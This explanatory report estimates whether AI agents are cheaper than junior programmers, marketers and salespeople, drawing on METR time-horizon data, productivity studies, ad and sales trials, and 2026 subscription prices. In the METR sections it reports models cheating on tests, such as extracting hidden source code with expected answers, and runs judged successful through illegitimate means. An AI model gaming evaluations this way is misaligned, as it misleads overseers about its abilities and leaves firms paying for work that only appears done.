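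For work that depends on knowing the firm, Epoch AI's results suggest assuming that all AI output will need changes. That output can still save money as a first draft. On a $361 task with an $86 review, if every draft needed repairs that took half as long as doing the job from scratch, the total would be about $267, a saving of 26%. If repairs took three quarters as long, the saving would be about $3.

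## Is AI cheaper than a junior programmer?

Programming is the easiest of the three kinds of entry-level work to compare, because researchers have given professionals and AI agents the same coding tasks and recorded how long the professionals took and how many tokens the agents used. On small, clearly described tasks, an agent's run typically costs a few per cent of what a person would be paid for the same work. Failed runs and the time experienced developers spend checking the code cost much more than that.

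### Measuring a task in human time

The timings come from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took 8 hours. The researchers then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

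> probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes and h is the model's time horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when its input is zero, which happens when t equals h. So a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half the tasks that take a person two hours. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 24 minutes, the formula gives a success rate of 64% on one-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

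The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than people. It also compares the human timings to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so those timings are a reasonable stand-in for a junior programmer's first weeks.

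Horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, and reports that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. The figures for newer models are very uncertain because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

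Researchers compare the costs by multiplying the tokens in each run by their price, then dividing by what a person would earn for the same task. Kwa and colleagues set the person's pay at $143.61 an hour, the average for a mid-level Google engineer. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human's pay. A tenth of that rate is $14.36, or 27% of the $52.70 an hour that a junior programmer costs, so the AI's cost advantage is smaller against a junior but still large.

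### Ord's case that agents are getting more expensive

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that a longer horizon may cost more to reach. He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. If horizons triple in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, AI stays at the same fraction of human cost. If the cost grows faster, the best agents become less competitive with people as they improve, and METR's trend shows what Ord calls "the Formula 1 of AI performance", which is possible but not practical.

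METR's total spending doesn't show whether AI is cheaper than a junior programmer, because METR keeps agents running well past the point where more tokens help. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the spending limit per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of one. Ord found the cheapest such line that touches each model's curve and called the point where they meet the model's sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon than the one before. He also marked a saturation point, where the limit has to rise by 10% to lengthen the horizon by 1%.

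His estimates, per hour of human work, compare with $120 for a human software engineer:

| Model | Cheaper end | Expensive end |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

At $350 an hour, o3 costs $525 for a 1.5-hour task and fails half the time, while the engineer costs $180. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but he acknowledged that the chart covered only a few models, that he hadn't plotted costs against release dates, and that METR had estimated the costs of the OpenAI models from those of the older and very expensive o1. He suspected that the OpenAI models'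 true costs were several times lower.

### A reply based on what the runs cost

One critic reanalyzed METR's records of individual runs in 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic took the successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the length of its 50% horizon. The critic estimated the cost of each run from token counts and posted prices, then divided it by the human cost of the same task. For recent leading models, the typical run cost about 3% as much as a human, and this ratio showed no upward trend from one model to the next.

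Unlike the other method, Ord's divides a spending limit by a horizon. The limit applies to every task in the test, but most tasks use only a small part of it. Suppose an agent solves one-hour tasks for $1 each and a few four-hour tasks for $16 each, and has a two-hour horizon. That horizon depends partly on the four-hour successes, so the agent needs a limit of at least $16 to reach it. Ord's method gives $16 ÷ 2, or $8 an hour, but the agent actually costs $1 an hour on the short tasks and $4 an hour on the long ones.

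This happens in the real data. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the model needed a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. Across models, the critic found that Ord's method overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much between models, it can also create a false trend.

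The critic then asked how fast horizons would have grown with less spending. With AI spending limited to a quarter, or even a thirty-second, of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. The tightest limits excluded some models, but enough remained to maintain that rate.

The reply is convincing on cost, because a business pays for the tokens it uses, not the limit it sets.

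The evidence on the trend is good but less complete. Successful runs may be cheap because agents succeed on the easier tasks of a given length. When the critic included failed runs, the median cost rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but barely changed for most other models. The token prices are also rough because the records don't separate input tokens from output tokens.

Even if AI continues to cost 3% as much as a person for the same task, the cost per task will rise as AI takes on longer tasks. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 129 days, the longest ones will become about seven times longer each year, and about seven times more expensive.

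Both calculations leave out the cost of review, although METR (2026), in a comparison of ways to measure ability, recommends counting every cost, not just tokens or human time. Failures matter more than the disputed token costs. If a firm tries an agent once on a task at its 50% horizon and has a person redo the failures, it pays 3% of the human cost for the attempt and 50% for the redone work, or 53% before review. At the 80% horizon, the total is 23% at the same cost ratio. If the critic's figure were ten times too low, the totals would be 80% and 50%, so AI would still be cheaper but would leave much less money for review.

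Retrying helps with only some failures. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Ord's curves do show that agents gain less and less from extra spending on open-ended work, which the reply doesn't address. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. People were better value once the budget passed a threshold, which was between zero and $3,300 depending on the model. Experiments accounted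 for most of the agents' costs, and METR hadn't tested the newest models. The speedrun is expert work, but agents could show the same diminishing returns on a junior's open-ended assignments, such as making a website faster.

### Two very large rewrites

Some real projects are far larger than anything in METR's tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving the 535,000 lines of code in Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub, which hosts code for software developers, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of this with support from a team, and that the AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer estimated that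 the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

The AI bill comes to at most 15 cents a line. The same money would pay a junior programmer for about 13 months, but no junior could write 800,000 working lines in that time. The fairer comparison is with the team of five, which would cost $1 million to $2 million for the estimated year or two, since a median software developer costs about $196,000 a year including benefits. The AI bill plus three and a half months of one developer's time comes to about $177,000. The real saving is smaller because that figure leaves out the supporting team's time. The estimate for doing the work without AI is also one engineer's guess. GitHub might never have paid $1 million for the rewrite, in which case AI led it to take on extra work rather than replace anyone's work.

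Skilled engineers directed both projects. They had to choose the design, divide up the work and recognise when the agents were going wrong. Rewrites also suit agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, whereas a junior programmer given a vague request by a client has no such guide.

### Does more code mean more product?

A rewrite mostly reproduces what a program already does, so the number of lines is a poor measure of what customers gain. For everyday development, the most detailed evidence comes from one software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they are added.

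Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to remove company-wide trends. They estimated that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase was company-wide and could have come from AI or something else.

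Developers didn't seem to be splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same months, spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. If AI caused the whole increase since early 2025, each extra pull request cost about $37 in tokens, and if it caused only the 1.5-fold part, about $61. That would buy 40 to 70 minutes of a junior programmer's time. Before the target, a developer produced one pull request for about every eight paid hours, so the extra ones look cheap. (These figures leave out a second AI tool, Cursor, and all the time spent on review.)

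The company was close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code. Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The gains were similar for junior and senior engineers, so AI didn't close the gap between them.

AI has increased the amount of code written much more than the number of finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

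If a team's costs stay the same, 180% more coding activity cuts the cost of each unit of activity by 64%, while 30% more releases cuts the cost of each release by only 23%. Extra spending on AI would reduce both savings. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and get it ready for users, and cheaper code doesn't speed up those steps much. Releases are an imperfect measure, since each one may now contain more, and a tool built for a firm's own staff may never be released publicly. But a firm that sells software earns money from what customers use, so the number of pull requests is a poor guide to its return on AI.

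### Which junior tasks to hand over

A senior developer's time costs more than a junior's, which limits how much review a firm can afford. If the senior reviewer costs $94 an hour and the junior $52.70, saving an hour of the junior's time pays for at most 34 minutes of review. If the agent succeeds only 80% of the time, that limit falls to about 27 minutes. The firm can afford a little more than that because the junior's own work would need some review too.

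Whether AI is cheaper depends heavily on who would otherwise do the job. In Kwa and colleagues' experiment on METR's own code, contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One simple fault took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to assess an AI's attempt. At that rate, AI would have to succeed about 70% of the time to beat a maintainer on the simple fault, but only about 8% of the time to beat a junior programmer as slow as the contractor. AI is therefore a much better substitute for a new junior than for one who has worked on the same program for a year.

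An agent is probably cheaper for fixing small bugs that a test can reproduce, writing routine tests, translating code between programming languages and building simple new websites. These tasks are all easy to describe and fairly quick to check. An agent is less likely to be cheaper for changes to old code that depend on unwritten knowledge, even when they look easy. In one METR task, maintainers took less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but AI models failed in all 30 attempts. Those models were older, but the company in He and colleagues' study also saw only small gains from AI in old code.

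Automated tests reduce the cost of checking an AI's work, but a person still has to read it. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes, because the agent had got its result illegitimately. A firm that relied on tests alone would have paid for that work.

At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Reassuringly, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that measure wouldn't detect code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

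In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review.

The company that He and colleagues studied could probably have afforded to keep its old standard of written comments on 39% of pull requests. Restoring it would have meant about eight more reviews with written comments per developer each month. Those reviews would cost about $190 at 15 minutes each, or about $750 at an hour each, compared with $856 for Claude Code. Finding the reviewers would be harder than paying for them, because the people who know the code well enough are the senior developers whose own output the company was trying to double.

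## Is AI cheaper than a junior marketer or salesperson?

An advertisement or a sales email works only if people respond to it, so the useful figure is the cost per response, such as a click, a reply or a sale. AI makes advertising material much more cheaply than a junior marketer does, and the results usually attract at least as many clicks. An AI sales conversation costs a small fraction of a human one, but the evidence on how many sales it brings in is mixed, and some of it comes from companies with a product to promote.

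### AI-made advertisements and real audiences

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recruited 2,234 Americans online and gave them 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person, and others with an agent based on GPT-4o that could write text, choose or generate images, and chat. People paired with the agent made 50% more ads each. Independent raters thought their text was better and their images slightly worse. Their ads were also more alike in wording.

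Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in early 2025, where people saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The average click cost $7.53. Clicks on the ads made with AI cost 12 cents more, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the difference in click rates. The participants weren't marketers, and nobody worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would add to one junior marketer's output.

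Cheaper production saves little because showing an ad costs much more than making it. Participants made about 3.9 ads each with a human partner and 5.8 with the agent. At a junior marketer's loaded labour cost of $41.70 an hour, an ad costs $7.20 to make without AI and $4.80 with it, before any AI charges. The $2.40 saving is a third of the price of one click. Each ad in the field test received nearly four clicks, so showing it cost around $30, and a normal campaign would spend far more on each ad. A firm therefore gains more from making ads that people click on than from making ads cheaply.

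Some AI-made ads get more clicks than a professional designer's. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) summarises a study by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, who tested images in an outdoor-activities company's Instagram campaign. Their AI system learned from the audience's responses which images worked. Its images had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for the designer's and 0.78% for those from an AI system that aimed only for attractive pictures. If the company paid by the number of views, each click on the learning system's images would have cost about a third less than a click on the designer's.

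Eighteen months later, the system's images scored 3.38% and the company's current human-designed campaign scored 3.24%. That difference would reduce the cost per click by only 4%. The season and the human designs had changed, and nobody had retrained the system, so the reason for the smaller gap is unclear. The first result also depends on the work of a single designer.

A larger study used display ads from Taboola, an advertising network. MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* dates the ads to the second half of 2023. MediaPost reports raw click rates of 0.76% for AI-made ads and 0.65% for human-made ads. But the two kinds did about equally well when the researchers compared pairs of ads that the same advertiser had run in the same campaign on the same day. According to a summary from the Technical University of Munich, AI ads did best when people took them for human work. The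 advertisers chose when to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it covers many more brands.

All of these studies measured clicks or attention rather than sales. For *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had purchase data from randomised experiments at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. In one, AI rewrote the titles of Google ads for a random half of 1.2 million products. The new titles got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' originals and produced no gain in sales. Fang and colleagues think the model, which the retailer hadn't trained for advertising, left out words that shoppers search for.

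AI-written product descriptions did better, raising sales by 2.1% in an experiment with 4.8 million shoppers. Nearly half of the retailer's own products previously had little or no descriptive text, so the AI did much of its writing where nobody had been doing the work.

### Choosing what to say, and to whom

A junior marketer who writes ten versions of an email also has to choose one to send. AI has made the writing very cheap but has helped less with choosing. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested 50 versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million people. Humans wrote ten of the versions, and an AI model wrote the other 40 by revising human drafts, guided by a second model that predicted which versions would do best.

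The six most successful emails were all AI-written, and people opened the best of them 45.1% more often than the best human-written one. But the predicting model ranked that winning email only 19th, and none of its ten highest-ranked AI emails beat the best human-written one. The email it ranked first came 43rd out of 50. A firm that sent that email without testing it on real readers would have done worse, on average, than one that picked a human-written email at random.

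The 45.1% overstates what a firm gains by replacing one human-written email with one from AI. Lee and colleagues compared the best of 40 AI emails with the best of 10 human ones, and the larger group was more likely to include a very good email. At most half of the AI emails beat the average human one. The advantage came from writing many versions cheaply and finding the good ones. Two smaller tests had similar results, with the best AI version 46.7% ahead for a phone notification and 36.2% ahead for another email. Lee and colleagues did not report sales for any of the three tests.

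Testing requires many recipients. In simulations based on the email test, about 10,000 were enough to find a version that beat the best human one. A shop with a large mailing list could manage that. But Meta also trained its predictive model on records of the advertiser's past experiments, and Lee and colleagues warn that the method may not work for smaller advertisers. A business with 800 addresses can't test 50 emails, so someone there has to choose by judgment, which is a large part of what it would pay a marketer for.

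AI can also write different messages for different customers. At a retailer that Fang and colleagues studied, one or two employees used to spend several hours a month writing a few dozen phone notifications for hundreds of millions of people. AI wrote nearly 2.7 million versions. In a one-day experiment with 13.7 million customers, the share who bought something rose by 3%, but the 1.6% rise in sales was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only about 40% of the AI group received AI-written messages, so the full effect may be larger. There was little labour to save, since even ten hours of a junior marketer's time costs only $417. Any benefit came from tailoring messages more finely than any firm would have paid people to do.

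Meta trained a model to write ad text using click rates as feedback. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in a large experiment that advertisers with the new model got higher click rates. Each advertiser also made about three more variations of their text, but there was no detectable increase in the number of ads they created.

### Two companies' own accounts

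SaaStr, which runs events and publishes advice for software companies, has an agent it calls its AI VP of Marketing. In one session the agent worked for 61 minutes, took 125 actions and cost $13.42. That is less than California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour and about a third of the cost of a junior marketer.

However, the session was mostly software development. An employee was using a leading model to build and analyse the agent, and SaaStr acknowledges that $13.42 isn't the full cost. If her time costs $100 an hour, eight minutes of it would about double the bill. The number of actions measures only how busy the agent was, and SaaStr doesn't say how many customers the agent brought in.

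Running the agent costs less than building it. SaaStr paid $94.51 to run it for one month, and attributes the low bill to using small models for routine jobs and running the expensive ones once a day. Having a junior marketer check the agent's output for half an hour each working day would cost about $440 a month, more than four times the AI bill.

*Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), an opinion piece for *Fortune* written with Joe Mohen, describes a firm that planned to hire several entry-level marketers at around $60,000 each. It instead hired one person at a considerably higher salary, who now designs its marketing material and builds software to compare customers' performance with their industry's. If "several" means three and the new salary is $120,000, the wage bill is a third lower than planned, but with two planned hires and a salary of $130,000, it is higher. Nobody lost a job,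 because the firm had never filled the junior positions.

Cohen also describes a website for which an agency had quoted $60,000. Three employees with no experience of building websites made it in three days, using a few hundred dollars of tokens. At a junior marketer's rate, their time would add about $3,000. The total is still far below the quote, but another agency might have charged much less. Both authors run technology-related businesses and chose which successes to write about, so their examples show that such results are possible but give little evidence of how common they are.

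### Selling by telephone and by chat

In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues published an experiment in which AI callers offered borrowers a loan renewal. When customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, the AI sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the AI said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%, and customers rated it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

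*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder kind of persuasion, getting people in China to repay overdue loans. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. People then took over the AI's cases and closed most of the gap, but nearly one percentage point remained a year later.

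Borrowers were less likely to promise an AI caller that they would pay, and less likely to keep the promise if they made one. Even after subtracting human callers' pay, Choi and colleagues found that AI was less cost-effective than people except on small debts, where the two were level. The calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting and training people, which would favour AI, and the cost of developing the software, which would favour people. The AI callers dated from around 2021, and current ones hold far better conversations. But borrowers may still make and keep fewer promises if they feel less bound by what they tell a machine.

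In a separate field experiment with 90,000 people, telemarketing calls that played a recorded pitch did significantly better than calls in which an AI held a conversation.

AI has done much better in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), volunteers discussed British policy questions in live chats with either an AI or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, the AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 5.6 points more than people selected through a four-round persuasion tournament. But the volunteers only had to say they had changed their minds, whereas a customer has to spend money.

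The closest comparison between AI and working salespeople comes from Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, a trial of a sales agent called Javo. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, mostly for hotels, holiday rentals and furniture, the trial randomly assigned visitors to Javo or to the site's own staff. Of the visitors who started a chat, 11.26% went on to buy or book with Javo and 11.20% with a person. The uncertainty runs from 5% worse than the staff to 6% better. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person, so dividing by the success rates gives:

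> Javo: $0.06 ÷ 0.1126 ≈ $0.53 per sale
>
> Person: $3.40 ÷ 0.1120 ≈ $30.36 per sale

This comparison understates what Javo would cost a website, because 6 cents is what its maker spends to run and monitor the agent, and a website would have to pay the maker's price. At $1 per conversation, the cost per sale would be about $8.90, still less than a third of the human figure.

Other reasons for caution are stronger. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that makes Javo, and nobody outside it registered or reviewed the trial. The paper is inconsistent about how far Javo could fall short of the staff and still count as matching them, giving 10% in one place and 7% in another. It is also dated before the period for counting refunds ended. Across the wider trial, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with a leading general-purpose model. These figures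 imply that the general-purpose model earned the sites about 6% less than having no agent, which would be surprising given other results. An independent trial could easily find a less favourable result.

Tests with simulated customers are cheaper but hard to trust. In one that Tannenbaum reports, the best general-purpose model scored 6.21 out of 10, about the same as human sellers with one to three years' experience (6.13) and below those with five or more (6.88). But when researchers scored a group of models with two different simulated customers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.24, so a model's score depended heavily on which simulated customer was used.

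### When a cheap sale is a bad bargain

A seller with a lower cost per sale can still make a firm less money. Suppose each sale is worth $100 before selling costs, and a person who costs $3.40 per conversation closes 10% of them. The firm makes $6.60 per conversation, at a cost per sale of $34. An AI that costs 6 cents per conversation but closes only 2% has a cost per sale of $3, yet it makes the firm only $1.94 per conversation. It would have to close about 6.7% to match the person. A firm with few potential customers should therefore be wary of giving them to a cheaper but weaker seller.

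The comparison is different when customers would otherwise get no answer. When shoppers asked about a product before buying, the retailer in Fang and colleagues' study had been sending an automatic message that no one was available. In an experiment with 44,614 of these shoppers, an AI chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, or 27 cents per shopper. At Tannenbaum's figure of $3.40 per conversation, paying people to answer would have cost far more than the extra sales brought in. At 6 cents per conversation, the chatbot pays for itself if the retailer keeps more than 22% of the extra sales as profit. The $3.40 and 6-cent figures come from a different company, but they are far enough apart that the conclusion probably holds.

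In further tests at the same retailer, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Shoppers who had the chatbot with a person as backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. A small firm's best first use of an AI seller may be answering enquiries that arrive at night or in languages its staff don't speak.

### From cost per message to cost per sale

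The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a junior salesperson spends just under four minutes on each email to a stranger, which costs $2, and an AI writes one for 2 cents. Finding and checking each contact costs 20 cents either way. Handling each reply takes $5 of someone's time. One reply in five leads to a meeting with a senior salesperson, and each meeting costs $100. One meeting in five ends in a sale.

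| | Person writes | AI writes, same replies | AI writes, fewer replies | AI writes, very few replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply rate | 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Emails per sale | 500 | 500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Writing | $1,000 | $10 | $50 | $100 |
| Contacts | $100 | $100 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Replies | $125 | $125 | $125 | $125 |
| Meetings | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| **Cost per sale** | **$1,725** | **$735** | **$1,175** | **$1,725** |

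Making each email 100 times cheaper cuts the cost per sale by 57% at best, and a tenfold fall in the reply rate cancels the whole saving. At that lower reply rate, the firm also has to email 5,000 people to make one sale, and a small firm in a specialised market may run out of people to contact.

Weaker replies can reduce AI's cost advantage nearly as much as fewer replies. If the reply rate stays at 5% but only one meeting in ten ends in a sale, the cost per sale with AI doubles to $1,470, only 15% less than with a person.

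Reply rates could fall because every firm can send messages cheaply. A manager with time to answer two sales emails a week replies to 5% of them when 40 arrive and 0.5% when 400 arrive, even if the emails are just as good. Each seller gains by sending more, but the crowded inbox lowers reply rates for all of them, including firms that send only a few careful emails. Ju and Aral found that AI makes ads more alike, which suggests that AI-written emails may also stand out less, but they didn't test this.

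None of these experiments shows whether AI has reduced replies. They don't track replies to unsolicited emails over time or follow such emails through to a signed contract. The falling reply rates in the table are therefore assumptions, and a firm would do better to measure its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 5% to 2.5%, it would need to send about 900 AI-written emails and 900 human-written ones. At the costs above, that comes to about $2,200, nearly all of it for the human-written emails.

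### Rules on automated selling

Tannenbaum cites a Californian bot-disclosure law and the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on telling people they are dealing with AI apply from August 2026. If disclosure still cut sales by 80%, as in the 2019 experiment, an AI seller's cost per sale would be five times higher. Javo introduced itself as an AI and reportedly still matched human staff. Customers may have become used to machines since 2019, or they may mind them less in a shop's chat window than on the phone.

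The law restricts cold calling with AI more tightly. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to get consent before using an artificial voice in sales calls to home or mobile phones, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. If one call in 5,000 led to a $500 payment, the average cost of a call would rise by 10 cents, which is more than a Javo conversation costs to run. A human caller who dials by hand doesn't need that consent, though other telemarketing rules apply.

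Email is less restricted. American law allows a business to email strangers without permission if each message includes a postal address and a working way to opt out. Keeping a list of people who have opted out costs little, but the firm loses a potential customer with each name added, and one that sends ten times as many emails will probably run out of potential customers sooner.

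## What can a small budget buy in late 2026?

A founder working alone has to pay for marketing, sales and programming from one small budget. At a labour cost of $30 an hour, $20 buys 40 minutes of someone's work, $100 buys three hours and 20 minutes, and $1,000 buys about four working days. How much AI work the same money buys depends mostly on how long the tasks are.

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst note for the data firm PitchBook, uses a representative agent task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. That is roughly 45,000 words in and 9,000 words out. At list prices, without caching, one attempt costs:

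> GPT-6.2 Sol: 0.06 × $2 + 0.012 × $10 = $0.24
>
> Claude Fable 5.2: 0.06 × $8 + 0.012 × $40 = $0.96

The table shows how many attempts each budget buys. DeepSeek-V4-Pro represents the cheap open-weight models, and its price is the off-peak rate its maker charges to host it. The long coding task is from tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), in which GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $7.09 per task.

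| Monthly budget | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Long coding task, GPT-6 Astra | Labour at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 83 | 20 | 315 | 2 | 40 minutes |
| $100 | 416 | 104 | 1,578 | 14 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| $1,000 | 4,166 | 1,041 | 15,782 | 141 | 33 hours 20 minutes |

Astra scored 62 on the coding tests, so perhaps nine of the 14 attempts that $100 buys would succeed. Each success would then cost about $11, or 23 minutes of labour, before anyone checked it. That is still cheap for a job that takes a person half a day, but not for a small fix. (GPT-6.2 Astra has lower rates. With the same number of tokens it would cost at most $5.67 per attempt, and $100 would buy at least 17.)

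### $20 a month

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell a subscription at about $20. The limits are hard to compare because each company describes them differently.

OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that ChatGPT Plus subscribers can send OpenAI's agents 5 to 45 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 160 with GPT-6.1 Sol, or 350 to 3,000 with the small GPT-6 Luna. A weekly limit may also apply, and failed tasks still use some of the allowance. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?* lists a five-hour limit and a weekly limit for Claude Pro but gives no message counts. According to Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, Google AI Pro, at $19.99, has four times the free plan's allowance, and long chats or complex requests use it up faster.

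Claude Pro doesn't include Anthropic's best model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Pro subscribers have to pay for Fable separately, at the same rates as metered use. A founder who wants Fable 5.2 for 20 tasks like Rolfes's would pay about $19 on top of her subscription.

By a rough estimate from OpenAI's own prices, a Plus subscriber who in a month uses up two or three five-hour windows of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets more than $20 of metered use. The *Codex rate card* lists a typical task at 2 to 15 credits with GPT-6.1 Sol. It also lists a million input tokens at 50 credits, and the same tokens cost $2 on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page, so a credit is worth about 4 cents and a task costs 8 to 60 cents. If each message is one task, a full window is worth between $9 (15 tasks at 60 cents) and $13 (160 tasks at 8 cents).

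Metered use makes more sense for software that runs by itself, such as a program that answers enquiries on a website, because ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro don't include API use. Simple jobs can go to a much smaller model. A task of Rolfes's size costs 1.2 cents with GPT-6 Luna, so $20 buys 1,666 attempts. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same list price, according to ModelIndex's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

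An open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop will be much weaker than the models in the table, so for most people with $20, renting DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the token is more practical.

Some buyers may not need to spend even that much. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* lists Codex as part of every ChatGPT plan, including the free one and Go, which costs $8 in the United States. Those two plans have lower limits, but a founder can test whether an agent can build her website before paying anything.

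### $100 a month

Claude Max costs $100 a month and gives five times Pro's usage, both per five hours and per week, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. Subscribers can use up to half of the weekly allowance on Fable models. Since October 2026, the plan has also included $100 a month in API credits, enough for 104 attempts at Rolfes's task with Fable 5.2. Anyone planning to spend $100 a month on metered Claude use is better off buying Max and claiming the credits. The credits work only for the API, so they can't extend the subscription once it reaches its limit.

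ChatGPT also has a $100 plan, Pro 100, which currently has no five-hour limit. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* reports that the plan's allowance for agents recently doubled. Google's $99.99 plan gives five times the usage of its $19.99 plan, so the price per unit of use is the same. Its $199.99 plan gives 20 times the usage of the $19.99 plan, at half the price per unit.

For a programmer, $100 a month may not be enough. OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer per month, with wide variation. Someone who mostly writes emails and product pages probably won't use up a $20 plan.

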